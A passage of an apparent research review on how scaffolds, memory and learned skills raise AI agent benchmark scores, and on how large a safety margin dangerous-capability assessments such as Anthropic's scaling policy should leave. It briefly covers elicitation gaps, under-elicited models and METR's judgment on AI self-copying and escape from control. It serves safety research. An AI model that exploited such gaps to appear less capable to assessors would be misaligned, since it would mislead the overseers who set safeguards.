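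A stronger model also has less room to improve, so a smaller gain in points doesn't prove that it needs less help. Live-SWE-agent, for example, removed a larger share of failures for the two stronger models in its experiment than for the two weaker ones.

### Written memories and the raw record

*MemoryTax* (Peng, 2026) tested three models on one long conversation from LoCoMo, a benchmark for conversational memory. The models answered 152 questions about the conversation, which has 419 turns in 19 sessions. Mem0 stores short extracted facts, while Zep organises facts in a graph. Pi is a coding agent that receives the conversation as a file and searches it with ordinary tools.

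| Method | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-6 Luna | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation in the input | 74% | 92% | 95% |
| Keyword search | 74% | 82% | 90% |
| Mem0 | 78% | 80% | 95% |
| Zep | 43% | 51% | 87% |
| Pi | 63% | 91% | 99% |

Mem0 beat giving the model the whole conversation only with GPT-4o-mini, the weakest model. That lead is about six questions in a single run, so it could be chance. With GPT-6 Luna, Mem0 trailed by 12 points, or about 18 questions, which is less likely to be chance. The evidence that a written memory doesn't help the stronger models is therefore better than the evidence that it helped the weak one.

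The stronger models are better at searching. In another coding agent, Claude Code, GPT-4o-mini almost never opened the conversation file and scored 29%, while Opus 5.5 scored 97%. Pi's lead over giving Opus 5.5 the whole conversation comes mostly from photo captions that only the coding agents could read. On the 88 questions that didn't involve photos, the two methods differed by one answer, but Pi cost less than half as much.

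A memory built by a weaker model can also limit a stronger model's score. All three models scored between 43% and 45% using a Zep graph built by GPT-4o-mini. With a graph built by Opus 5.5, they scored 66%, 71% and 87%.

Mem0 may still save money when many questions concern the same history. With Opus 5.5, building Mem0's memory cost $25.88, more than the $17.84 spent answering all 152 questions from the whole conversation. Each question was cheaper once the memory was built, so Mem0 would become cheaper overall after 596 questions.

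Peng used one of LoCoMo's ten conversations, ran each combination once and had GPT-4o-mini grade the answers leniently. The whole conversation fit in every model's context window, so the results may not hold for an agent with months of records.

### The benefit and the tax

*Memory Tax*, a larger study with a similar name, compared 11 memory systems with plain search over the original history, using three benchmarks and three models. It defines "memory benefit" as what a system gains on questions that plain search gets wrong, and "memory tax" as what it loses on questions that plain search gets right. The system's net value is the benefit minus the tax.

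The memory systems scored below two rounds of plain search in 90 of 99 comparisons. The average gap across the benchmarks grew from 5.7 points with Qwen3.5-4B to 6.5 with Qwen3.6-27B and 8.1 with GPT-5.6 Luna, the strongest of the three models. The researchers traced the gap to facts that the systems had dropped, or had split up or reworded in ways that made them harder to find by search. On LongMemEval, a test of questions about past chats, the accuracy of one system, SimpleMem, rose from 73.6% to 82.8% when it could also search the original history.

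These experiments compare ways to store a history and also show how much a model gains from having one at all.

| Benchmark | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.6-27B | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongMemEval, no history | 9.0% | 9.0% | 17.6% |
| LongMemEval, plain search | 72.2% | 81.4% | 90.0% |
| PersonaMem-v2, no history | 20.9% | 25.6% | 28.5% |
| PersonaMem-v2, plain search | 36.2% | 48.7% | 48.4% |
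| MINT-Eval, no history | 2.3% | 3.8% | 8.5% |
| MINT-Eval, plain search | 26.1% | 33.1% | 34.5% |

On all three benchmarks, both larger models gained more from the history than the smallest, Qwen3.5-4B, did. On LongMemEval, for example, the larger models each gained 72 points, compared with 63 for Qwen3.5-4B. However, the larger models benefited less from elaborate ways of storing the history.

With Qwen3.5-4B, workflows and strategies distilled from past tasks could beat retrieved trajectories on web tasks, but several methods did worse than retrieval on tool-use tasks. The researchers didn't test whether this changes with a stronger model.

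### What the ARC-AGI-3 adapter carries forward

The clearest case of a large scaffold gain for a very strong model comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, which develops the benchmark, tested the same model in two scaffolds. The Standard harness gives every provider's model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses context-management features that OpenAI designed for its own models. The table shows scores and approximate total costs at four of the six reasoning settings.

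| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains the mechanism. OpenAI's models write private reasoning before they act, but the official harness discarded it after every move. The model could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. As a result, the model had to work out the same game repeatedly.

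The adapter keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next. When the conversation gets too long, it replaces the history with a shorter version (compaction) instead of cutting off the beginning. These two settings raised the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games and reduced the text it wrote to about a sixth.

The stronger model gained more, with the best score rising by 37.2 points for GPT-6 Astra and 25.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two figures come from different sets of games, and OpenAI has a commercial interest in making its models look good. But ARC Prize ran the Astra test itself, and that gain is far too large to be noise.

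GPT-6 Astra wrote unusually precise notes in the Standard harness, recording objects, rules and plans in a compact shorthand. But it couldn't use reasoning that the scaffold had deleted. The adapter's gain is not self-improvement, because OpenAI's engineers designed its features and the company trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the adapter to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% in the Standard harness. Astra leads by 55 points when both models use the Standard harness, and the adapter adds the other 37 points of the 92-point difference.

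### Comparisons that change only the scaffold

On familiar coding tasks, the choice of scaffold now makes little difference to strong models. Liu and Han (*What Does a Harness Buy?*, 2026) ran seven models in the minimal mini-SWE-agent and in two full products, Claude Code and OpenCode. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the scaffolds' average scores differed by at most 1.5 points. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 to 38 of them in each scaffold.

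Liu and Han also reran the same combinations without changing anything. Switching scaffolds typically changed the outcome on 13% of the tasks, the same share as repeating a run. But some pairings showed real differences. On a larger set of tasks, Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds, apparently because OpenCode doesn't continue responses that reach the length limit.

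METR (2026) looked for a similar effect on time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. METR compared its own general-purpose scaffolds with Claude Code for Claude Opus 4.5 and with Codex for GPT-5. Claude Code beat METR's scaffolds in 50.7% of resamples of the results and Codex did in 14.5%, so neither product was significantly better or worse. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed the result. One possible reason is that companies build these products for people who check in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering more help, although there was no user to reply.

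Scaffolds differ more in token use than in success rate. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested two models in three scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. The same model's success rate varied by 0 to 8 percentage points across scaffolds, but one scaffold used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another.

*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) covered a wider range of office and software work, with seven scaffolds and ten models. For nine of the models, the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 5.0 to 9.5 points on the 274 general tasks. For Qwen3.8-27B it was 39.2 points, because the model did very badly in two scaffolds. In one of them, Goose, it kept calling a file-reading tool that Goose doesn't have, while other models used the command line to read the same files.

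Models with higher average scores varied less between scaffolds (a rank correlation of −0.76). GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest, but the share of tasks it completed in full still varied by 9.1 points. Yao and colleagues ran each combination of model and scaffold only once. If repeated runs changed as many outcomes as in Liu and Han's experiment, chance alone would separate the best and worst of seven scaffolds by about 4 points.

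Whether the gains shrink also depends on the type of task. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, found that OpenHands' lead over mini-SWE-agent on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard fell from 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 5.5 with a stronger model. On more open-ended work, such as writing a whole program, the pattern reversed, and only sufficiently capable models could reliably use a complex scaffold.

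### A better scaffold or a newer model?

A few experiments let us compare the gain from a scaffold or memory with the gain from a model upgrade on the same tasks. All differences are in percentage points.

| Tasks | Gain from scaffold or memory | Gain from newer model |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | 37.2 (adapter, GPT-6 Astra) | 54.9 (GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness) |
| SWE-bench Verified, Darwin Gödel Machine subset | 30.0 (self-rewriting, Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | −1.0 in the starting scaffold, 9.5 in the evolved one (Claude 3.5 to 3.7 Sonnet) |
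| SWE-bench Verified, 45 hardest tasks | at most 1.5 (average difference between scaffolds) | 2.2 (Claude Opus 5 to 5.5 in Claude Code) |
| One LoCoMo conversation | 4 (Mem0, GPT-4o-mini) | 18 (GPT-4o-mini to GPT-6 Luna) |

The last upgrade spans several generations, so it overstates what one new model adds. The second row shows that an upgrade can bring no gain when the scaffold makes poor use of the new model's ability. Liu and Han's results for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and its replacement, V4.1-Flash, suggest the same. The newer model scored 3 points higher in Claude Code, 3 points lower in mini-SWE-agent and 18 points higher in OpenCode, although 45 tasks are too few to measure such differences precisely.

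When an agent's scaffold is already sound, rewriting it or adding a memory has typically raised scores on coding and web tasks by zero to eight points. A newer model often adds more. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) finds that a stronger model generation often improves the success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.0 by more than 10% in the same scaffold. On WebArena, a newer model without memory slightly outscored ReasoningBank's original agent with memory. Liu and Han also cite Agents' Last Exam, where scores varied by 4.9 points across five scaffolds with the same model, and by 16.8 points across twelve models in the same scaffold.

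Other comparisons suggest that the choice of scaffold matters about as much as the choice of model. According to *Doc2Harness* (2026), scores on the Claw-SWE-Bench benchmark varied by 27.4 points between scaffolds and 29.4 between models. But Liu and Han point out that one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the test and 73.4% with a complete one, so poor connections may account for some of the variation.

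Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed results for 18 models on a public leaderboard and found that scaffolds explained more of the variation in scores than models did, after accounting for price and benchmark. In the most extreme cases, a specialised scaffold reached the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost, which they equate to two years of falling prices. Their comparison measures value for money, so it leaves out any advantage a model has that comes with a higher price. Most of the specialised scaffolds were designed for the benchmark they were tested on and might do less well elsewhere.

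### Which gains fade and which persist

Stronger models need help with general technique least. Scaffolds once had to tell models how to find the right file, edit it safely and run the tests. *Harness Engineering* (2026) notes a reported score of about 74% on SWE-bench Verified for mini-SWE-agent, which supplies almost none of this guidance. Further engineering can also increase token use more than ability, as in a study by Ben Sghaier and colleagues that Liu and Han cite. With a fixed model, 35 successive releases of one scaffold nearly doubled token use but brought no significant gain.

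Gains from specialist knowledge have lasted longer. On SpatialBench, which tests the analysis of spatial biology data, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 38.4% in a basic scaffold, 48.1% in Claude Code and 61.7% in a scaffold made for such work. *SpatialBench* (2025) argues that better base models alone are unlikely to remove this kind of difficulty. On SkillsBench, human-written skills helped three frontier models at least as much as they helped the average agent. Later models could learn some of this knowledge in training, particularly where it is public.

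Stored private facts remain useful to stronger models because a model can't learn from public data what a user said last week or how a company labels its database. Strong models may have less need for a separate system to select and summarise these facts, because they can search the original records. They are less reliable at rewriting their own memories. By the end of a long series of puzzles, GPT-5.5 was doing worse with a memory it had rewritten than with no memory.

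Context management will matter as long as models retain nothing between calls, but the work is moving from outside developers to the companies that train the models. Gundlach and colleagues expect scaffolds to stay important or become more so. They also speculate that a company may gain an advantage over outside developers by tailoring its model and scaffold to each other.

Stronger models may also be better at using what they accumulate. When Wang and colleagues let agents rewrite their memory, skills and tools in ARC-AGI-3, Claude Opus 4.8 gained twice as many points as GPT-5.6 Terra, which had a lower score to begin with. Two models are too few to establish a trend.

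## How large a margin should a capability assessment leave for these gains?

Before a release, developers and outside assessors test whether a model could do dangerous things, such as help someone build a biological weapon, and use the results to choose safeguards. They test the model at one point in time, but agents that run on it can keep improving for as long as people use them. A score just below the threshold for stronger safeguards is therefore not very reassuring. Assessors need a margin below the threshold that is wide enough that later gains are unlikely to cover it.

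The best way to set the margin is to measure the gain on the same kind of task the assessment uses, because published gains range from nothing to nearly 50 percentage points. Without that measurement, 15 points seems a reasonable minimum when assessing serious dangers. That would cover most of the gains measured on held-out tasks, but not the largest.

### What a test of a fresh agent misses

An assessment can fall short of what later users achieve because the assessors' scaffold held the model back, as ARC Prize's standard scaffold did with GPT-6 Astra. It can also fall short because the agent goes on to collect memories, skills and tools after the test. Together these make up the elicitation gap:

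elicitation gap = shortfall from the test scaffold + gain from accumulated material.

A test that starts every task afresh can't detect the part of the gain that an agent accumulates across tasks. For example, an assessor who ran only the stateless version of Continual Learning Bench would have missed the whole gain.

Accumulated material can also lower performance. Agents lost 8 to 12 points on SkillsBench when they used skills they had written in advance. Such losses don't justify a smaller margin, because users who notice a drop can delete the skills, while those whose agents improve will keep them. Safety depends on how capable the more successful users' agents become, so a margin based on the average gain would be too small.

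Whether a gain comes from learning or from extra attempts also matters less here. If the assessors allowed one attempt and a user can make fifty, the margin has to cover the difference, at least for tasks where failure does no lasting damage and the user can recognise a success. But assessors can repair faulty graders, and then need no margin for them.

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes the usual reasoning behind these tests. The developer tests the model with a "bounding adversary", such as an expert team, that should be at least as dangerous as future users. If the team can't get dangerous results out of the model, the users probably can't either. But scaffolding may improve radically after release, and a team working today can't easily stand in for users who have those later methods.

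### The first estimates of the gap

In 2023, researchers had little idea how to compare a gain on a mathematics test with a gain on a coding test. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. Take a model trained with an amount of computing power C, and measure its score with some enhancement, such as a search tool. Then estimate C′, the training compute that a model without the enhancement would need to reach the same score. The result is

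compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C.

Toolformer, for example, is a fairly small model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3, which took about 20 times as much compute to train, on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics. On those tests, the tools were therefore worth more than a twentyfold increase in training compute.

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of running the model, compared with before |
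|---|---|---|
| Tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | Same |
| Retrieving text similar to the current text | Over 43 on one word-prediction test, less on others | Under 1.1 times |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many tests | 10 times |
| An agent that searches through solutions (LATS) | Over 10 on HumanEval | About 80 times |
| Choosing among 100 answers with a trained checker | Over 26 on a mathematics test | 200 times |

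Davidson and colleagues found that most of the enhancements improved performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would. Any extra training the enhancements needed typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. They concluded that many people besides the developer could raise a model's abilities after release. They suggested a "safety buffer", in which protective measures start at a capability level below the one considered hazardous.

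They took the figures from other researchers' papers and had little confidence in any single one. A compute-equivalent gain of 5 doesn't make a model as useful as five times the training compute would. For example, a calculator helps only with calculation, while more training tends to help with most tasks. They left open how much the gains add up when several enhancements are combined, and whether the gains grow or shrink with larger models.

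Some of the estimates are no longer good guides to margins. Kapoor and colleagues later found that LATS was no more accurate on HumanEval than a few cheap repeated attempts, so little of its tenfold gain may come from its elaborate search. Many current models also reason before answering, even without a special prompt. Their test scores already include that benefit, so adding a margin for it would count it twice.

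*Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* tried to predict further gains in the same unit. It carries a warning that it contains a lot of guesswork.

### Converting a gain into months

Gains are easier to compare with the pace of AI progress when both are expressed in months. The conversion uses the 50% time horizon from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that an agent is expected to complete half the time.

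If a better scaffold multiplies the time horizon by k, and new models double it every D months, the gain is worth

months of progress = D × log₂(k).

Suppose scaffolding multiplies the task length an agent can handle by 1.5, and this length doubles every four months as models improve. Scaffolding then gives today's model the task length that models would otherwise reach in 4 × log₂(1.5) = 4 × 0.585 ≈ 2.3 months.

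With a doubling time of seven months, the gain from the same scaffold would equal 4.1 months of progress. Faster progress makes a gain smaller in months, even though the agent can do the same things. A margin in months helps decide when to test again, but the distance to a danger threshold has to be measured in units of capability.

The conversion assumes that the trend stays steady and that the scaffold extends the time horizon by the same factor whether the horizon is short or long. It also assumes the trend comes from models alone. If scaffolds improved along with the models, part of the four-month doubling already comes from scaffolding. METR measures time horizons on software tasks, so the result may not apply to laboratory work or persuasion.

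Most experiments report success rates rather than task lengths, so converting their results requires another assumption, that doubling a task's length halves the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). Under this assumption, a scaffold that multiplies the time horizon by 1.5 also multiplies the odds by 1.5, which raises a 50% success rate to 60%. The table applies this conversion to four published gains, using a doubling time of four months.

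| Experiment | Score before and after | Odds multiplied by | Months of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xia and colleagues: tools made during the task, SWE-bench Verified | 70.6% to 75.4% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Edy and colleagues: advice from practice tasks, AppWorld | 44.3% to 60.2% | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| Zhang and colleagues: self-rewritten scaffold, SWE-bench Verified subset | 20.0% to 50.0% | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| Moll and colleagues: tested skills, MedAgentBench | 40.6% to 88.8% | 11.6 | 14.1 |

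These figures are rough because they treat all the tasks in a benchmark as equally hard and assume that performance on medical records follows the four-month trend, which nobody has shown. If doubling a task's length cut the odds to a quarter instead of a half, every figure in the last column would halve.

Assessors could also have avoided the eight-month margin for the self-rewritten scaffold by using an established public scaffold, which would have left them needing almost no margin for that gain. This approach is harder to apply to the gains from practice and tested skills, because an agent has to work in the environment to get them.

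Errors in the original measurement can be larger than a modest gain. METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. The upper end is 2.2 times the central estimate, or 4.4 months of progress at the same doubling time, which is nearly twice the 2.3 months from the scaffold. A careful assessor would allow for both the measurement error and the scaffold gain.

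### Which numbers survive in Anthropic's policy?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, used to include numbers for this problem. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. The tests therefore had to give warning early enough for the company to prepare those safeguards.

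The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records what happened to the numbers.

| Version | When to assess again | Buffer below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | After three months of accumulated improvements | 6× |
| 2.0 to 2.2 (October 2024 to May 2025) | After a 4× rise in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements | No number, but informal forecasts of later gains |
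| 3.4 (July 2026) | A Risk Report every three to six months, with extra analyses for some models | No number |

Anthropic dropped the 6× buffer in October 2024, explaining that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict the precise buffer a model needs. The 4× and six-month triggers lasted longer but do not appear in the body of version 3.4. The change was already visible in the contents list of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which has a chapter on Risk Reports but none on capability assessment.

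Effective compute includes gains from better algorithms as well as more hardware, so a 4× rise means the improvement that four times the training compute would bring. In a footnote to version 3.4, Anthropic uses a ninefold yearly rise as an illustration. At that rate, a 4× rise takes 12 × log(4) / log(9) = 7.6 months, and a 6× rise takes 9.8 months. If the old buffer was also in effective compute, it was about four times as large as the gain from the scaffold that multiplies task length by 1.5. This comparison is rough because the two conversions use different trends.

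Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) dealt with frozen models more directly than version 3.4 does. Anthropic committed to checking existing models as well as new ones, and to treating six months of improvements in prompting, scaffolding and fine-tuning as a reason for a full assessment. It used calendar time because it had no way to measure the size of these improvements. But an agent can improve in much less than six months. The Darwin Gödel Machine's search took about two weeks, and SimSkill built its library of traffic-simulation skills in about 80 hours.

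A full assessment under version 2.2 had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold without surprising advances in widely accessible enhancements, meaning techniques that a moderately resourced group could use. If Anthropic couldn't show this, it had to treat the model as having crossed the threshold. Testers had to consider the scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting available to a realistic attacker. Anthropic also included headroom in case someone modified the model through its fine-tuning products or stole it in the months after testing, though it said these future effects were very difficult to estimate. Neither case covers a customer whose agent improves through ordinary use.

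Version 3.4 uses a reasoned argument about risk instead of fixed triggers. Each Risk Report must present test results and other evidence about capabilities, but the policy's main text doesn't mention scaffolds or agent memory. Anthropic must publish an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or when it finds that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks. If users build better agents around a model that is already public, that doesn't clearly meet either condition, so the next regular report might be the first to consider the gain.

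Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale and that models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes. Both are also reasons to leave a margin, but they concern the model itself rather than what an agent accumulates.

METR allows for later improvement without setting a numerical margin. It had earlier concluded that incremental development of models similar to GPT-5 was unlikely to create risks from automated AI research or from AI systems copying themselves and escaping control. It then judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be a low-risk improvement of this kind. Because the earlier conclusion covered a range of possible successors, it leaves some room for modest gains, but readers can't tell how large a gain would overturn it.

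### Typical, largest or measured gain?

Suppose a developer strengthens its safeguards when a model could score 60% on some test of dangerous ability, and a fresh agent scores 45%. Let m be the margin. The developer then acts if

45% + m ≥ 60%.

If the developer allows for a typical gain on coding and web tasks with a sound scaffold, the margin m is at most eight points, so the total is at most 53% and the developer does nothing more. If it allows for the largest well-supported gain, the 48 points from GRASP's tested skills, the total is 93% and it acts. It can also let the agent practise on similar tasks and measure the gain. If the result is 10 points, with a plausible range from 4 to 16, the central estimate gives a total of 55%, but the upper end gives 61%.

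The right choice depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let F be the cost of unnecessary safeguards and M the cost of missing a danger. The developer should act if the chance that later gains will cross the threshold is greater than

F / (F + M).

If missing a danger is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act once the chance of danger reaches 10%, so the margin has to cover nine out of ten possible gains. The median gain is the right margin only if both mistakes are equally bad, which is hard to defend for catastrophic risks.

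If the developer in the example set its margin at the largest gain from any field, 48 points, it would act on any model that scored 12% or more. The test would then hardly distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones, and people might stop taking its warnings seriously.

Measuring the gain avoids both problems if the agent gets a fair chance. The assessors should start from a strong scaffold and test on tasks that the agent hasn't practised. They should also build several memories, since identical procedures can produce memories of quite different quality. If users could have a stronger model write the advice, the assessors should do the same, because it more than doubled the gain on AppWorld in the Daedalus experiments.

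The length of practice also matters, because gains can peak and then fade. A user can save a copy of the memory while it works well, so the margin should reflect the agent's best performance rather than its last. Assessors then need to retest that version of the memory on new tasks to rule out luck.

This need not be expensive. Building the AppWorld memory cost about $110, although a search for a better scaffold can cost far more.

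Assessors may themselves produce a library of dangerous skills. One participant in the discussion of *We are likely in an AI overhang, and this is bad* describes a dilemma in which assessors either miss relevant capabilities and create false confidence, or amplify those capabilities in public. Assessors would avoid most of the second problem if they kept the memories private and published only the size of the gain.

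*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of such a figure. With a budget of eight hours on an H100 graphics processor, the researchers raised an agent's score on InterCode CTF, a set of security exercises, by more than 40% relative to the baseline. From a baseline of 50%, for example, a 40% relative gain would be 20 percentage points. The study also covered retraining the model, so the figure isn't a clean estimate of the gain without retraining. The exercises come from a competition for high school students, and the gain may differ on harder tasks.

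### The case for a small margin

When assessors already use a good scaffold, others may gain little by switching to a different one. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found no advantage for either product over METR's own scaffolds, and earlier tests with other models had similar results. A participant in the overhang discussion doubts that companies could get much higher SWE-bench scores by building scaffolds for that purpose. The three to five points that Live-SWE-agent gained over a very simple scaffold support this view.

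However, these comparisons cover only the scaffold an agent starts with. METR did not let the agents accumulate material over many tasks, so its result justifies a small margin for the test scaffold but provides little evidence about the gain from memory.

Ye and colleagues could not confirm a gain from ReasoningBank on web tasks, and long runs often lost their early gains. A new model also tends to add more than memory does, so a developer that leaves room for its next model may already have covered ordinary gains from memory.

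Wide error ranges are less of a reason to dismiss a small margin when both sides of a comparison use the same tasks. In the discussion of *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a commenter, apparently from METR staff, explains that much of the uncertainty in time horizons comes from the set of tasks, so differences between models are generally significant. The same should be true of one model with and without memory, so assessors could measure a moderate gain even where the absolute score is uncertain.

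### The case for a large margin

Large gains do occur on tasks the agent hasn't practised. GRASP's skills added 17 to 48 points for the five models on MedAgentBench. Claude Opus 4.8 gained 34 points on ARC-AGI-3 by rewriting its memory, skills and tools, although it learned while playing the games it was scored on. Both settings had clear feedback and recurring features to learn.

Some dangerous work, such as attacking computer systems, has the same features. An attacker can often tell at once whether an attempt has worked, and software can check many of the steps. Laboratory work gives slower and less certain feedback, and the agent may not see the result at all. This suggests a larger margin for cyber tests than for biological ones, at least for gains an agent makes by itself. But people can supply an agent with specialist skills in either field, and human-written skills raised SkillsBench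 scores by an average of 16.6 points.

Malicious users also don't need a method that works reliably. If a thousand people try to improve an agent and one succeeds, that person can copy or share the result. A developer can respond by restricting access to a model it hosts, but it can't recall weights that people have downloaded. The margin for an openly released model therefore has to cover years of further improvements in scaffolds.

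A large distance to the threshold can also make up for weak testing. In the discussion of *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a member of the company's Alignment Stress-Testing team acknowledged that an earlier assessment had significantly under-elicited the model. But the model was so far below the thresholds that even better elicitation was unlikely to push it across them. This protection shrinks as models approach the thresholds, which is when a good estimate of the gain is most valuable.

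### Missing data on dangerous tasks

The published gains come mostly from software repair, web errands, games and office work, and it is uncertain whether they apply to tests of dangerous ability. Wei and colleagues' figure is a starting point for cyber tasks, but it doesn't show how much a current frontier model would gain from weeks of accumulated memory. The available experiments fall even further short of what an assessor needs to know about biological and chemical weapons.

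The most useful missing figure is the difference in performance between a fresh agent and an experienced one on the same held-out dangerous-capability tasks, with the same model and budget. This figure should be a range across several independently built memories, because a cautious margin depends on the upper end. Assessors also need to know how the gain grows with spending on practice, since a criminal group and a government can afford very different amounts.

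Researchers have also rarely measured how gains combine. A better scaffold, a skill library and repeated attempts might each add 10 points alone but only 15 together, because they fix some of the same failures. They might also add more than 30 points together, for example if a better scaffold makes an agent's memories more accurate. Until assessors test the combination, adding the separate gains could make the margin too large or too small.
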